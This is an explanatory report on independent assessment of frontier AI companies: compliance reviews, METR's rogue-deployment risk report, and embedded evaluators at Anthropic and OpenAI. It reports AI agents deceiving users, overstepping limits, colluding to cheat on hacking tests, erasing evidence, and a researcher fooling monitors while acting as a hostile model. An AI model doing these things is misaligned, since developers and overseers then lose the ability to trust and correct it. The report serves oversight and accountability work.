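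Homewood and colleagues expect compliance to improve partly because employees tend to perform better when they know an audit is coming. Employees may also tell reviewers about problems they have not reported to senior management. Competitors would learn whether a company was keeping its promises, which matters because some frameworks define acceptable risk relative to what rivals have released.

The proposal sets out six design questions and three possible answers to each.

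| Question | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does the review? | One of the Big Four accounting firms | A Big Four firm and an AI evaluation firm | A Big Four firm and specialists in several fields |
| What can they see? | Organisation charts, board minutes, signed statements, public documents | The same, plus internal procedures and reports, and staff interviews | The same, plus working messages, meetings, system logs and technical access to models |
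| How do they judge compliance? | Directly against the framework's wording | Against a short list of concrete controls | Against a detailed list of controls |
| What do outsiders learn? | That a review took place | The public learns the overall result, and key stakeholders get a summary | The public gets a summary, and key stakeholders get detailed results |
| What happens if the company falls short? | It delays nothing | It delays certain actions until it complies in a few key areas | It delays certain actions until it complies in a wider set of key areas |
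| When does the review happen? | Whenever the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

Choosing a reviewer involves a trade-off between two kinds of expertise. The Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) have long experience of compliance work and confidential material but know little about frontier AI. Evaluation groups such as METR have the opposite strengths. Homewood and colleagues also consider consultancies, AI audit firms, security firms and law firms. Lawyers are good at interviewing witnesses, and legal privilege may protect what they find, but they rarely have the technical knowledge to do the whole review.

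Reviewers' access to information probably matters most. A reviewer with minimal access would probably miss a mistake like testing the wrong checkpoint, which shows up only in internal test reports or conversations with the people who ran the test. But wider access also creates more chances for leaks. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by outside parties at publicly listed firms between 2000 and 2020. They suggest tracking which files reviewers open and keeping the most sensitive documents in supervised rooms.

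To judge compliance, reviewers may have to turn a vague promise into something they can check. For example, if a company promises that its safety case will stay accurate after release, it could list controls that support this, such as naming two employees to monitor the safety case, reviewing threats every quarter and holding a meeting after each release. A reviewer would then check a random sample of such controls and record whether each was in place. Reviewers could also grade how mature each process is, from improvised to fully optimised, but Homewood and colleagues think this goes beyond a compliance review.

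Some commitments are too vague for a company to break. A 2025 version of Anthropic's framework said the company "may also solicit" the views of outside experts before making certain decisions, so it would comply whether or not it asked them. Homewood and colleagues recommend stating the conditions under which a company must consult experts. If a commitment is still too vague to break, the reviewer should say so instead of marking it as passed.

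A detailed public report gives a company more reason to fix its problems but could also damage its reputation or expose weaknesses to attackers. The nuclear power industry has a precedent for disclosing very little: an operator can announce that its industry association has reviewed a plant while the results stay confidential.

A company also has to decide in advance which actions it would delay if it failed, such as a training run, an internal deployment or a public release. Even the comprehensive option does not require full compliance first, because that would leave the company little flexibility. Any delay gives staff a reason to fix problems, but it can also tempt them to choose the quickest fix over the best one.

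Companies can mix the three approaches, though some combinations make little sense. For example, an evaluation firm would have little to do in a review based only on organisation charts. Homewood and colleagues think leading companies could manage either a minimalist or a more ambitious version as their first review. The minimalist version would offer outsiders very little, since the company could announce that a review had happened without giving the result. The more ambitious version would tell the public whether the company had kept its promises.

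Even a thorough compliance review checks only whether a company follows a particular document. Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, says the company's separate "frontier compliance framework" has no binding provisions on internal deployment, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. If Calvin is right, a review against that document alone could find the company fully compliant without examining how it uses unreleased models.

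Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote an independent report on the Hugging Face attack, raises a broader objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Cotra calls auditing safety policies a valuable role but worries that the discussion is "putting the cart before the horse". There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. A compliance review can still establish whether a company ran the tests it promised, but someone also has to investigate how dangerous its systems are.

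### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Progress Report* (2025) announced a plan to investigate that danger by assessing each developer "as an entity" and combining the results into a picture of the industry. METR published its first attempt, the *Frontier Risk Report*, on 19 May 2026. It examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could have started a "rogue deployment" in February or March, meaning a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission.

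Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their unedited reasoning. It also provided non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and the pace of progress. METR wrote a private report for each company, got that company's approval for any non-public details METR wanted to disclose, and then wrote the public report. METR organised the evidence into means, motive and opportunity.

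METR assessed means using six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that agents could complete software projects that take human experts days or weeks if progress was easy to check. In one benchmark, for example, they rebuilt complex programs in a different programming language without seeing the original code. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating what an opponent would do.

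To assess agents' motives, METR relied more on real incidents than on tests of how models tend to behave. It documented 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR rated incidents by how far the agent had knowingly exceeded its limits and how hard it had tried to hide this. Agents facing difficult tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to look as if they had. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken extreme action to gain long-term power.

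On opportunity, METR found that the companies' monitoring systems caught many instances of bad behaviour but varied in quality. A METR researcher working inside Anthropic acted as a hostile model and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. However, the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they could have read the researcher's notes. Models at the time needed to write out their reasoning on hard tasks, and monitors could read that reasoning, so METR concluded that a model would find it very difficult to evade them.

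METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active company investigation or kept one running against a determined effort to shut it down. Testing a single released model could have supported only part of this conclusion. It might have shown that agents were good at programming and poor at stealth, but not how well each company monitored them.

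The report names the companies involved in some incidents. Futurism's *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced* (2026) describes an internal OpenAI model that ignored an instruction to use particular software and then inserted code to erase the evidence, and an Anthropic agent that exploited a loophole after its user had told it not to cheat. But companies could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves, and METR tried not to invite comparisons of their safety or capabilities, so readers cannot use the report to work out which company was safest. METR explains that its work depends on good relationships with the companies, and that this influenced the design of the pilot and smaller decisions.

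METR acknowledges other limits and says the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". A company could withdraw at any point before it approved the use of its information, and nobody would announce its withdrawal. METR mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions, so some supporting details were removed without a note. It was also reluctant to challenge redactions, and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. However, the companies could not veto the public report. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

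Companies could withdraw silently, and those with worse evidence would have had more reason to do so, which makes the report less reliable as a picture of the whole industry. This matters less for its conclusions about the four companies that stayed. The other concessions mostly gave METR reasons to soften its findings, which makes its warning about small rogue deployments more credible and its reassurance about large ones somewhat less credible.

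METR has since turned this approach into a standing proposal. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* covers three questions about a developer's internal work, none of which depends on a product launch: what the developer's incidents show about its models and whether training may be hiding worse behaviour, whether agents could get away with serious harm, and how much AI is speeding up the company's research.

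### How often to assess a company

A company-wide assessment can follow a regular schedule that doesn't depend on when models are released. METR finished its assessment window on 16 March and published nine weeks later, and no launch was on hold for the result. For risks from misaligned models, METR considers periodic assessment of a company much more promising than the usual practice of assessing one model at its public release.

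Homewood and colleagues point out that under a fixed schedule, staff may behave better around the expected date and relax afterwards. Reviews triggered by an event, such as a release or a serious incident, can take advantage of this, because staff are then most careful when the risk is greatest. But problems can build up during long gaps between events, and companies will resist a review that might delay a launch. If there is no schedule at all, a company can put off a review until its record looks good.

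Brundage and colleagues suggest combining regular checks, tests of each new model and automated monitoring, which would avoid some of these problems. In a typical year, auditors might spend January and February examining a developer's security, release rules and safety culture. When the developer finishes a new model in May, the auditors would test it and check that staff had followed those rules. Software would run all year and alert the auditors if, say, someone switched off a filter or gave the model a new tool. A lead auditor would combine this evidence, so a worrying alert in June could prompt new questions about rules that had looked sound in February.

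Because models can be dangerous before release, Brundage and colleagues include major training runs among the events that should prompt a review. A developer could also notify auditors before it gives a new model wide access to internal systems, even if it has no plan to sell that model.

METR wants companies to log misbehaviour by their agents and let independent researchers lead, or at least closely check, investigations of the worst incidents. Investigators would try to establish what the agents did, whether they deceived people or worked together, and whether something in their training caused the misbehaviour. They would need to run the models involved and analyse training data, which is much more than a few days of ordinary testing allows.

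OpenAI invited three outside investigators from METR to examine the Hugging Face attack. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that they found about 1,200 agents had worked together to cheat on the hacking tests. The team had too much data to read by hand in the time available, so it relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part. The investigators noticed no lies in Sol's analysis but were not confident that they would have caught any. A review after an incident can examine one event in depth, but it may be hard to complete without help from the systems under investigation.

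The right interval for the calendar-based work is uncertain. Homewood and colleagues suggested 12 months for both of their stronger options, and Illinois's audit duty is also annual. That may be too long for evidence about models' abilities. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved on benchmarks at about 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to METR's figures in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. At that pace, an assessor would have to return after a little over six months (roughly four to eight across the confidence interval) to see the progress that used to take a year. These figures come from one company, and governance does not necessarily change faster when models do.

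### When an earlier finding expires

An assessment is useful only while the facts behind it remain true. Brundage and colleagues would suspend a certificate after an important change, so they want each certificate to state the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers get access. Similarly, organisations in information security and aviation have to keep meeting the requirements after certification.

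A change rarely invalidates everything at once. For a hypothetical developer, the effects might look like this.

| Change | What auditors should check again | What may still hold |
|---|---|---|
| A more capable model | Its abilities and behaviour, and whether safeguards and monitors can contain it | Findings about data-centre security and the wording of the release rule |
| A new tool for the same model | What the product can now do, and whether filters cover the tool | Scores on written questions without tools |
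| A looser filter | How easily attackers can get past the safeguards | Abilities measured with the filter off |
| A new release rule | Whether the rule is sound and staff follow it | Test results for models already released |

A new model can also make an old finding less reassuring, even if the finding is still true. Security that was good enough for last year's weights may be too weak for a model that criminals or foreign governments would want much more. Some findings should still apply to later models. If auditors discover that managers ignore the release rule, for instance, the company should have to show that it has fixed this before anyone assumes the next launch will be different.

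Reassuring findings about abilities go out of date fastest, because they usually depend on something that a model cannot yet do. METR's conclusion in the spring depended partly on models needing written reasoning for hard tasks. By September, the UK AI Security Institute's tests suggested that Astra could solve much harder problems without written reasoning than its predecessor could. Astra might still need written reasoning to organise a rogue deployment, but METR's earlier finding could not establish this.

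Dates in a report help readers see what it covers. For example, METR published a low-risk verdict on Anthropic in November 2026, but it applied only to the company's models as of 15 July. It did not cover two more models whose training runs Anthropic completed between August and October.

Auditors still have no agreed standard for how large a change must be to require a new review. If every adjusted prompt required one, auditors would never finish, and companies would have a reason to delay useful safety fixes. But a developer could change a product almost completely and keep its certificate if only a new model name triggered a review. Brundage and colleagues suggest that companies warn auditors about planned changes, and that auditors avoid overreacting to small ones. The two sides could also agree on specific limits before the assessment starts, such as a rise in a test score or any new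 access to the internet, so that the company could not later dismiss an inconvenient change as too small.

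## What changes when assessors work inside the company?

An assessor who visits a developer once a year has to rely on the company to report what has changed since the last visit. In an embedded assessment, outside assessors work inside the company, usually in its offices, with roughly the same access to systems, staff and documents as an employee. They could work remotely, as some employees do, but *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, by Charnock and colleagues, focuses on on-site work, partly because it allows tighter security.

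Having assessors work inside the company is safer than having them test remotely. A remote tester needs credentials that work over the internet, and anyone who stole them would get the same access. If that access included the model's internals, the thief might be able to copy the weights or remove safety controls. On site, the developer can insist on company laptops and keep sensitive material in the building, so it can show assessors more.

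The main benefit of working inside the company is access to the systems it actually uses. A developer could build a copy of its internal setup for remote testers, but the testers would find it hard to check the copy's accuracy, and it would go out of date whenever staff gave their agents new tools or permissions. On-site evaluators can also investigate unexpected findings quickly by asking the engineer who built the system or requesting another log. After an incident, they may already have the contracts, accounts and background knowledge that a new team would need time to acquire.

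Embedded evaluators can also watch a model during training, and may see signs of bad intentions in its reasoning before it learns to leave them out. Charnock and colleagues point out that the rate at which OpenAI's o3 mentioned that it might be in a test rose from 2% to over 20% during one stage of training. They also cite Hacker-Opus, a reward-seeking model at Anthropic. The company's automated alignment tests did not detect severe misalignment in it, although it was strongly inclined to join a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack.

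### Seven design questions

Charnock and colleagues set out seven questions that a developer and its evaluators need to settle before they start.

| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What do evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents, security controls and permissions for those agents, model alignment | At least all three |
| How do they gather evidence? | Infrastructure, staff, documents | All three, with access equal to that of employees who do comparable work |
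| How long do they stay? | A fixed period, until they finish, or continuously | Continuously |
| When do they come? | At the developer's discretion, on a schedule, after certain events, or unannounced | Where continuous work is not yet feasible, scheduled visits with follow-ups after serious incidents or major changes |
| What terms apply? | Access rights, security rules, evaluator independence, legal protection | Agree on all four in advance |
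| What does the public learn? | Nothing, that the assessment took place, a summary, or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
| Who hears about serious problems? | Nobody in particular, a senior employee responsible for safety, an oversight body such as the board, or a government body | The senior employee, then the oversight body if the problem is grave or unresolved |

The three subjects in the first row cover whether an agent would try to do something harmful (alignment), what it could reach if it tried (permissions), and whether anybody would notice in time (monitoring). Charnock and colleagues start with internal use because developers often give the agents they use themselves more freedom than the ones customers use, and because the first pilots had shown that outsiders could study internal use. They would later add the protection of model weights and any agreement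 to slow development.

What "employee-like access" means depends on the employee, since a new sales recruit and a senior safety researcher see very different things. Charnock and colleagues use as their benchmark either staff who carry out similar risk assessments or senior alignment researchers, depending on the task. Evaluators would also get any further information they requested unless the developer gave them a specific reason for refusing. This default matters because nobody can predict every record that an unexpected finding will make relevant.

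Each kind of evidence helps to check the others. Suppose a policy requires staff to review every serious alert within an hour. An evaluator could trigger a harmless test alert, look up how staff handled earlier alerts, and ask the night shift what usually happens. Any one of these checks might make the company look better than it is, but using all three makes a gap between policy and practice much harder to miss.

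The argument for keeping assessors at a company continuously is that the company changes quickly. Other industries already have continuous inspection. American law requires a federal inspector to be present when a slaughterhouse kills animals for food, and the nuclear regulator stations at least two resident inspectors at each power plant. A visit of fixed length is cheaper and easier to plan, but the assessors may run out of time just as they find something interesting, and they cannot check whether a fix still works six months later.

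Evaluators who work continuously inside a company may grow too friendly with the people they assess. Charnock et al. suggest rotating the evaluators or having non-embedded colleagues periodically review their findings. Rotation requires more people who understand the company's systems, and they are scarce, so periodic review looks more practical for now.

Unannounced visits would make it harder for a company to prepare a favourable picture. Nuclear and food inspectors use them routinely. At an AI developer, a surprise visit might require staff to arrange supervision at short notice or even pause a large training run. A company that volunteers for assessment can also decline such visits. They make more sense for checking things that staff could change in a day, such as the permissions of a group of agents, than for assessing the behaviour of a model that has already finished training.

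Under the recommended terms, the evaluators would keep editorial control over what is published. The developer could correct factual errors and remove narrowly defined kinds of sensitive information, but could not remove a finding just because it was embarrassing. The evaluators would say whether a redaction affected their conclusions. Some agreements might instead include an exit clause, which lets the developer stop publication. That could persuade a nervous company to take part, but if the developer used the clause, readers would learn only that an assessment had taken place, and might wrongly take this as a good sign.

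Quarterly public reports are too slow for urgent problems, so evaluators would also have an escalation route. A named executive would be responsible for the company's response, and evaluators could bypass that person and go to the board or a body such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company would also publish which recommendations it accepted and why it rejected the others. Charnock and colleagues also want a route to government if the company's own bodies fail to act, but concede that this may be difficult to establish while participation is voluntary.

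### What it costs the developer

Developers' most obvious worry is that secrets will leak. Evaluators on site may overhear conversations or learn things nobody has written down, such as how engineers approach a difficult problem. Companies fear that evaluators will share what they learn with rivals, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

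Charnock and colleagues propose seating evaluators away from unrelated work, limiting each person to the systems they need, and screening notes before they leave the building. Evaluators could also accept a waiting period before joining a competitor. In American banking, certain senior examiners must wait a year before taking a job with a bank they supervised. If the waiting period is strict enough, evaluators might pose less risk than the developer's own staff, who may be free to move straight to a rival. But some of these protections can obstruct the assessment. If a company supervises every conversation and reads every note, employees will be less willing to tell an evaluator about a problem.

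The second drawback is legal and reputational risk. A court may order a company to hand over what its assessors wrote, as happened to the bank Capital One with a security consultant's report on a data breach. Evaluators could promise to warn the developer of any such demand and ask the court to keep the material confidential. Even so, a company that invites scrutiny takes on risks that a more secretive competitor avoids. Charnock and colleagues accept that developers will have to bear much of this risk, since an assessment that could never embarrass anyone would provide little assurance. The evaluators need protection too, so the contract could include a safe harbour, a promise not to sue them for good-faith testing within the agreed scope.

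Assessments also take up the time of engineers, lawyers and security staff. Standard contracts and a single contact person at the company would help. The burden on evaluators may be relatively heavier, because so few organisations can do the work. Some may have to move staff away from pre-release testing, so outsiders could end up knowing less about a company's next product even as they learn more about the company itself.

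### The first engagements

METR carried out the first embedded assessment in March 2026, when one of its researchers spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the researcher's access to internal systems. METR used the results in its *Frontier Risk Report*. The assessment was a one-off pilot with only tentative plans for a follow-up. METR's account mentions no formal way to escalate a serious finding if Anthropic had refused to act on it.

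METR and Redwood Research tried a similar exercise at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August, with one researcher each. The Straits Times reports that the researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI had someone accompany them on site, and they worked on its devices, which never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and a broad summary was published on 22 October. The evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted from the summary.

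Both exercises found monitoring weaknesses that the developer had not known about. OpenAI says it has since fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes when they published. A continuous assessment would have let them check the fixes.

During the same weeks, a separate team investigated the attack on Hugging Face. The investigation was not part of clearing a model for release, and OpenAI agreed to it after its agents had done the damage. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe its terms in unusual detail. Two of them work for METR, and the third came from Redwood.

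OpenAI and the team agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions they had, how they reasoned, and whether they tried to conceal their actions. OpenAI asked for one of the seven, on whether the hacking benchmark itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. The team was not to examine some of the most important questions for deciding whether a similar attack could happen again: whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, and whether the company's own investigation and planned repairs were any good.

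The investigators were originally due to spend two days on site at the end of July. After they pointed out gaps in their data, OpenAI invited them back for two more visits in August, making six days in all. Their collection of transcripts grew from about 285 to roughly 1,300, and they spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. The additional visits substantially improved their understanding. For example, they had taken a term in the agents' messages for a phase of a joint project, and learned only on the third visit that it was an agent's name.

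Wijk and colleagues spent six days inside OpenAI but still had large gaps in their access. They could not run the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and they could not retrieve data directly from OpenAI's infrastructure. They got interviews and most of the relevant transcripts, but not the access to models and training data that METR wants for such investigations.

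They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them about $400,000 worth of free model use for their analysis. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except a description of the scope and terms. It let them publish only thirty of the more than one hundred verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning in the private report, and they paraphrased some of the others. They say OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the public report notes it. They also admit that they worried a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this worry affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions, but their admission shows how much a voluntary arrangement can influence assessors even when they aren't paid.

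### Anthropic's pledge and the Accenture arrangement

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised on 12 September 2026 to host an outside review team with continuing access. Its members would have desks in Anthropic's offices, company laptops, and permissions similar to those of the staff who assess risk internally. According to Charnock and colleagues, Amodei would let the company redact material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to third parties, but not a finding just because it was unfavourable. As promised, these terms match most of what they recommend. However, "commercially sensitive" is a broad category, and at an AI company it could cover much of the evidence about how a model was trained.

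Six days later Anthropic named Accenture as its first partner, with Faculty leading the work. Anthropic says the evaluators will be able to follow a model through training, observe decisions about how the company builds and deploys it, and speak directly to employees. They can also report incidents and check whether the company is keeping its safety commitments. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, and Anthropic is funding Accenture directly for now.

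The scope is therefore wide, but the announcement left the practical terms open. Anthropic said it was still working out many of the details and that nobody had yet set standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. It did not say how many evaluators would come, when they would publish, or what would happen if they and the company disagreed. Until Anthropic settles those points, outsiders will find it hard to judge how rigorous the arrangement is.

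Accenture will not be the only evaluator. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership* reports that the deal is non-exclusive and Accenture plans to do similar work for other developers. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic was also talking to METR about METR taking part with its own funding. METR has since received employee-level access and used it for its November report on how far AI had accelerated Anthropic's research. The pledge has therefore already produced one substantial public assessment.

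### OpenAI's first phase

Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI in September. On 16 November the company announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside AI models. OpenAI says the projects help it meet its commitments under the White House accord.

| Assessor | Task | Access | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Assess whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, records of flagged behaviour, monitoring systems, some researchers | Agreed claims, models and periods |
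| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and assess its monitors | Checkpoints, records of the model's behaviour in training and tests, monitoring records | One training run in the first phase; only a preliminary agreement on the monitors |
| Transluce | Look for gaps in the tests of alignment that OpenAI runs late in training | Models, safety documents and researchers | Only those that OpenAI has approved |
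| Goodfire | Study model internals to monitor and debug training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | No precise public definition of that access; the main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo's terms are the most detailed. Its six specialists will spend four months examining four claims about subversion, which means covertly working against the developer's intentions: that training did not reward it, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Apollo can test the claim about training by examining code and data, sending questions to intermediate checkpoints, and viewing both a model's reasoning and the rewards it received, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. A tester who had only the finished model for three days before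 release could do almost none of this.

OpenAI has the right to withhold material but has agreed not to do so simply because something looks bad. Apollo can talk to employees OpenAI has authorised and can propose others. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if someone outside that group approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance.

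A further rule bars Apollo from publishing what an employee says in those conversations unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for two weeks in October. Apollo could look for the gap in the monitoring records and report it from those. If it couldn't access the records, it would have to ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could tell readers about the refusal and explain how it limited its conclusions, but could not report what the engineer said.

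The rule is reasonable. Employees can be mistaken, the company has to answer for a formal statement, and Apollo avoids publishing rumors. But an assessor most needs informal testimony when the official records are incomplete, which is also when independent confirmation is hardest to get.

Apollo will publish two reports, one on training incentives and the other on evaluations, internal use and whether OpenAI could detect subversion. Each will cover methods, conclusions and the questions Apollo could not assess. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publicly describe how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them, and this is its main recourse in a dispute.

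These terms are better than the summer's. In the monitoring exercise at OpenAI, the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions, and in the Hugging Face investigation the company could remove almost any non-public fact. The improvement varies across the four projects, though. For example, OpenAI says Goodfire will publish what it learns as the work progresses, which is much vaguer than Apollo's commitment to two reports.

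METR's task is narrow, but according to OpenAI's announcement, as quoted by Mowshowitz, it can set its own priorities and design its own experiments within the chosen training run and the agreed access. If misbehaviour is common in the company's largest run, METR has a good chance of finding it. A clean result would be much weaker evidence about other runs, including smaller ones that turned the same model into a product.

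By the end of November, the four assessors had announced plans but no results. Apollo has not said when its pilot begins. Even if the pilot started on the day of the announcement, it would last until mid-March 2027.

### How close this comes to employee-like access

Few employees at any large company can see everything, so a limit on one database would not break Altman's promise of "employee-like access". But an ordinary researcher at OpenAI can talk to colleagues without prior approval and read what they write to one another. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the four assessors could use the company's internal Slack, where much of that conversation takes place, and that only two seemed to be allowed to talk to employees.

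Restricting assessors' contact with staff slows them down and makes it harder for them to learn what to ask for. They can request a document only if they suspect it exists, and newcomers often find out what exists by chatting freely with colleagues. Von Arx likewise argues that interviews help researchers find their blind spots. A list of approved contacts is also likely to favour people the company expects to give a good account of its work, even if nobody intends that.

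Others object to how much OpenAI decides. In many cases the company can approve each member of an assessor's team, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The magazine also notes that OpenAI describes METR's project as less expansive than the alignment assessment METR proposed in October. Ideally, METR wanted the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions, including training code and simulation tools. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's project looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. It may still make the models safer, but a project read mainly by the developer's own researchers tells outsiders less about how safe the models are.

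OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list, and that there is a process for obtaining statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads frontier assurance at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, which it chose because they matter most for checking important safety claims.

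The reply is partly convincing. The industry has no agreed standard, Anthropic had said much the same in September, and trying new arrangements on a small scale is sensible. But OpenAI already had guidance to work from. Charnock and colleagues had published detailed recommendations, the AI Evaluator Forum had outlined minimum conditions, and METR had said what it needed for this project. The lack of a standard also doesn't explain why Altman promised employee-like access.

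Compared with those recommendations, the first phase does well in covering alignment and monitoring, and in OpenAI's promise not to hide unfavourable findings from Apollo. It falls well short on access to staff. Apollo's work lasts a fixed four months, which is long for this field, and its two reports fall short of continuous quarterly reporting. Mowshowitz is right that the projects do not meet Altman's pledge, although OpenAI started them voluntarily. How OpenAI responds to the assessors' first requests for more access will be better evidence of its intentions than the announcement's wording.

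### Release decisions and internal use

Most of this work concerns what happens before or apart from a release. Charnock and colleagues exclude tests of a finished model from their proposal because those usually need only ordinary access to it. OpenAI, quoted by ITPro, similarly separates sustained on-site investigations from outside work that mainly evaluates models already deployed or about to be.

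The monitoring exercises at Anthropic and OpenAI examined internal use, as does Apollo's study of whether models have attempted subversion inside the company. Goodfire's project concerns training. All of these address risks inside the company, but none of them shows whether a new chatbot will help a customer make a weapon.

Three of the other projects could affect a release. Apollo will examine unreleased models to see whether strong tests bring out subversion, which is relevant to launching any of those models. METR's findings about the large training run would matter if OpenAI planned to release a model from that run. Transluce's work would have an indirect but possibly longer-lasting effect, because a gap it found in OpenAI's alignment tests could change how the company judged later models.

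Accenture's work at Anthropic is the closest to ordinary pre-release assessment. Red-teaming models and testing their safeguards are standard steps before a launch, and evaluators already on site could begin well before the final version is ready. They might also notice if staff tested the wrong checkpoint. But Anthropic has not said that any launch will wait for Accenture's findings.

The assessors' influence may depend on timing. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol to its first outside users on 26 June and launched Astra about ten weeks later, on 3 September. At that pace, a four-month assessment could start before a model was finished and end after its public release. Apollo's conclusions could affect the release of such a model only if Apollo shared them during the assessment and someone at OpenAI had the authority and willingness to delay the launch.

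## What makes an assessor independent as an organisation?

An assessor who spends months in a developer's offices can still belong to a separate organisation. This gives the assessor some protection, because the developer cannot dismiss another organisation's staff or order them to rewrite a conclusion. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, outside assessment can also add "methodological independence". This means that not every test reflects the developer's ideas about what could go wrong.

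An assessor that is a separate organisation may still depend on the developer for money, access, future jobs or permission to publish. Readers have to check each of these, because an assessor can be free in one respect and constrained in another. For example, METR took no payment for its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports in early 2026, but Anthropic had the right to veto the reviews.

| Part of independence | What to check | Example of a problem |
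|---|---|---|
| Ownership and governance | Who holds shares in the assessor and who appoints its board | A developer, or its rival, has a seat on the board |
| Income | Who pays, what share of income each payer provides, whether pay depends on the result, what else the assessor sells | One developer provides half of the assessor's income |
| Staff and personal ties | Shares, recent jobs, job talks, relatives and close friends at the developer | The lead evaluator is negotiating for a job there |
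| Scope and method | Who chose the question, the tests and the time allowed | The developer excludes its riskiest system |
| Publication | Who can block, delay or cut a report, and on what grounds | The developer removes an embarrassing finding |

The size of a payment matters less than how badly the assessor needs it. A $200,000 contract is 1% of the budget of an assessor that raises $20 million a year, but it might be half the income of a three-person firm. If the assessor discloses only that the developer paid for the work, readers can't tell which case applies.

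The assessor Apollo Research charges developers, generally at market rates. Under its policy, *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it refuses any payment that depends on the result and accepts no separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Staff with a financial interest in a developer take no part in evaluating it. These rules remove some conflicts of interest, but Apollo still has an incentive to win further contracts from developers.

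Control over scope can be harder to notice than a payment. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* points out that the access an evaluator gets shapes its whole method. An assessor that can see only a model's outputs cannot run a test that requires fine-tuning, even if it is free to choose its own tests. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack took no payment from OpenAI, but their agreed scope excluded the quality of the company's planned repairs.

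An assessor can also be free to reach its own conclusions without controlling what is published. When METR reported on the pace of Anthropic's research in November 2026, Sam McCandlish wrote that METR had "complete independence to form their own conclusions" and also that "we redacted a lot", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). By this account, METR reached its own view, but Anthropic decided how much of the supporting evidence the public could see.

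### What AEF-1 requires

Transluce founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations. The forum published its standard AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, on 4 December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. The standard comes with a checklist for each evaluation, so evaluators report on their own independence.

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) quotes and criticises the clauses on independence. One clause requires that the developer did not exercise "organizational or financial control" over the evaluator. Another requires the evaluator to clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest, including any shares a competitor of the developer holds in the evaluator. The checklist also covers whether anyone working on the evaluation is also employed by the developer or a direct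 competitor.

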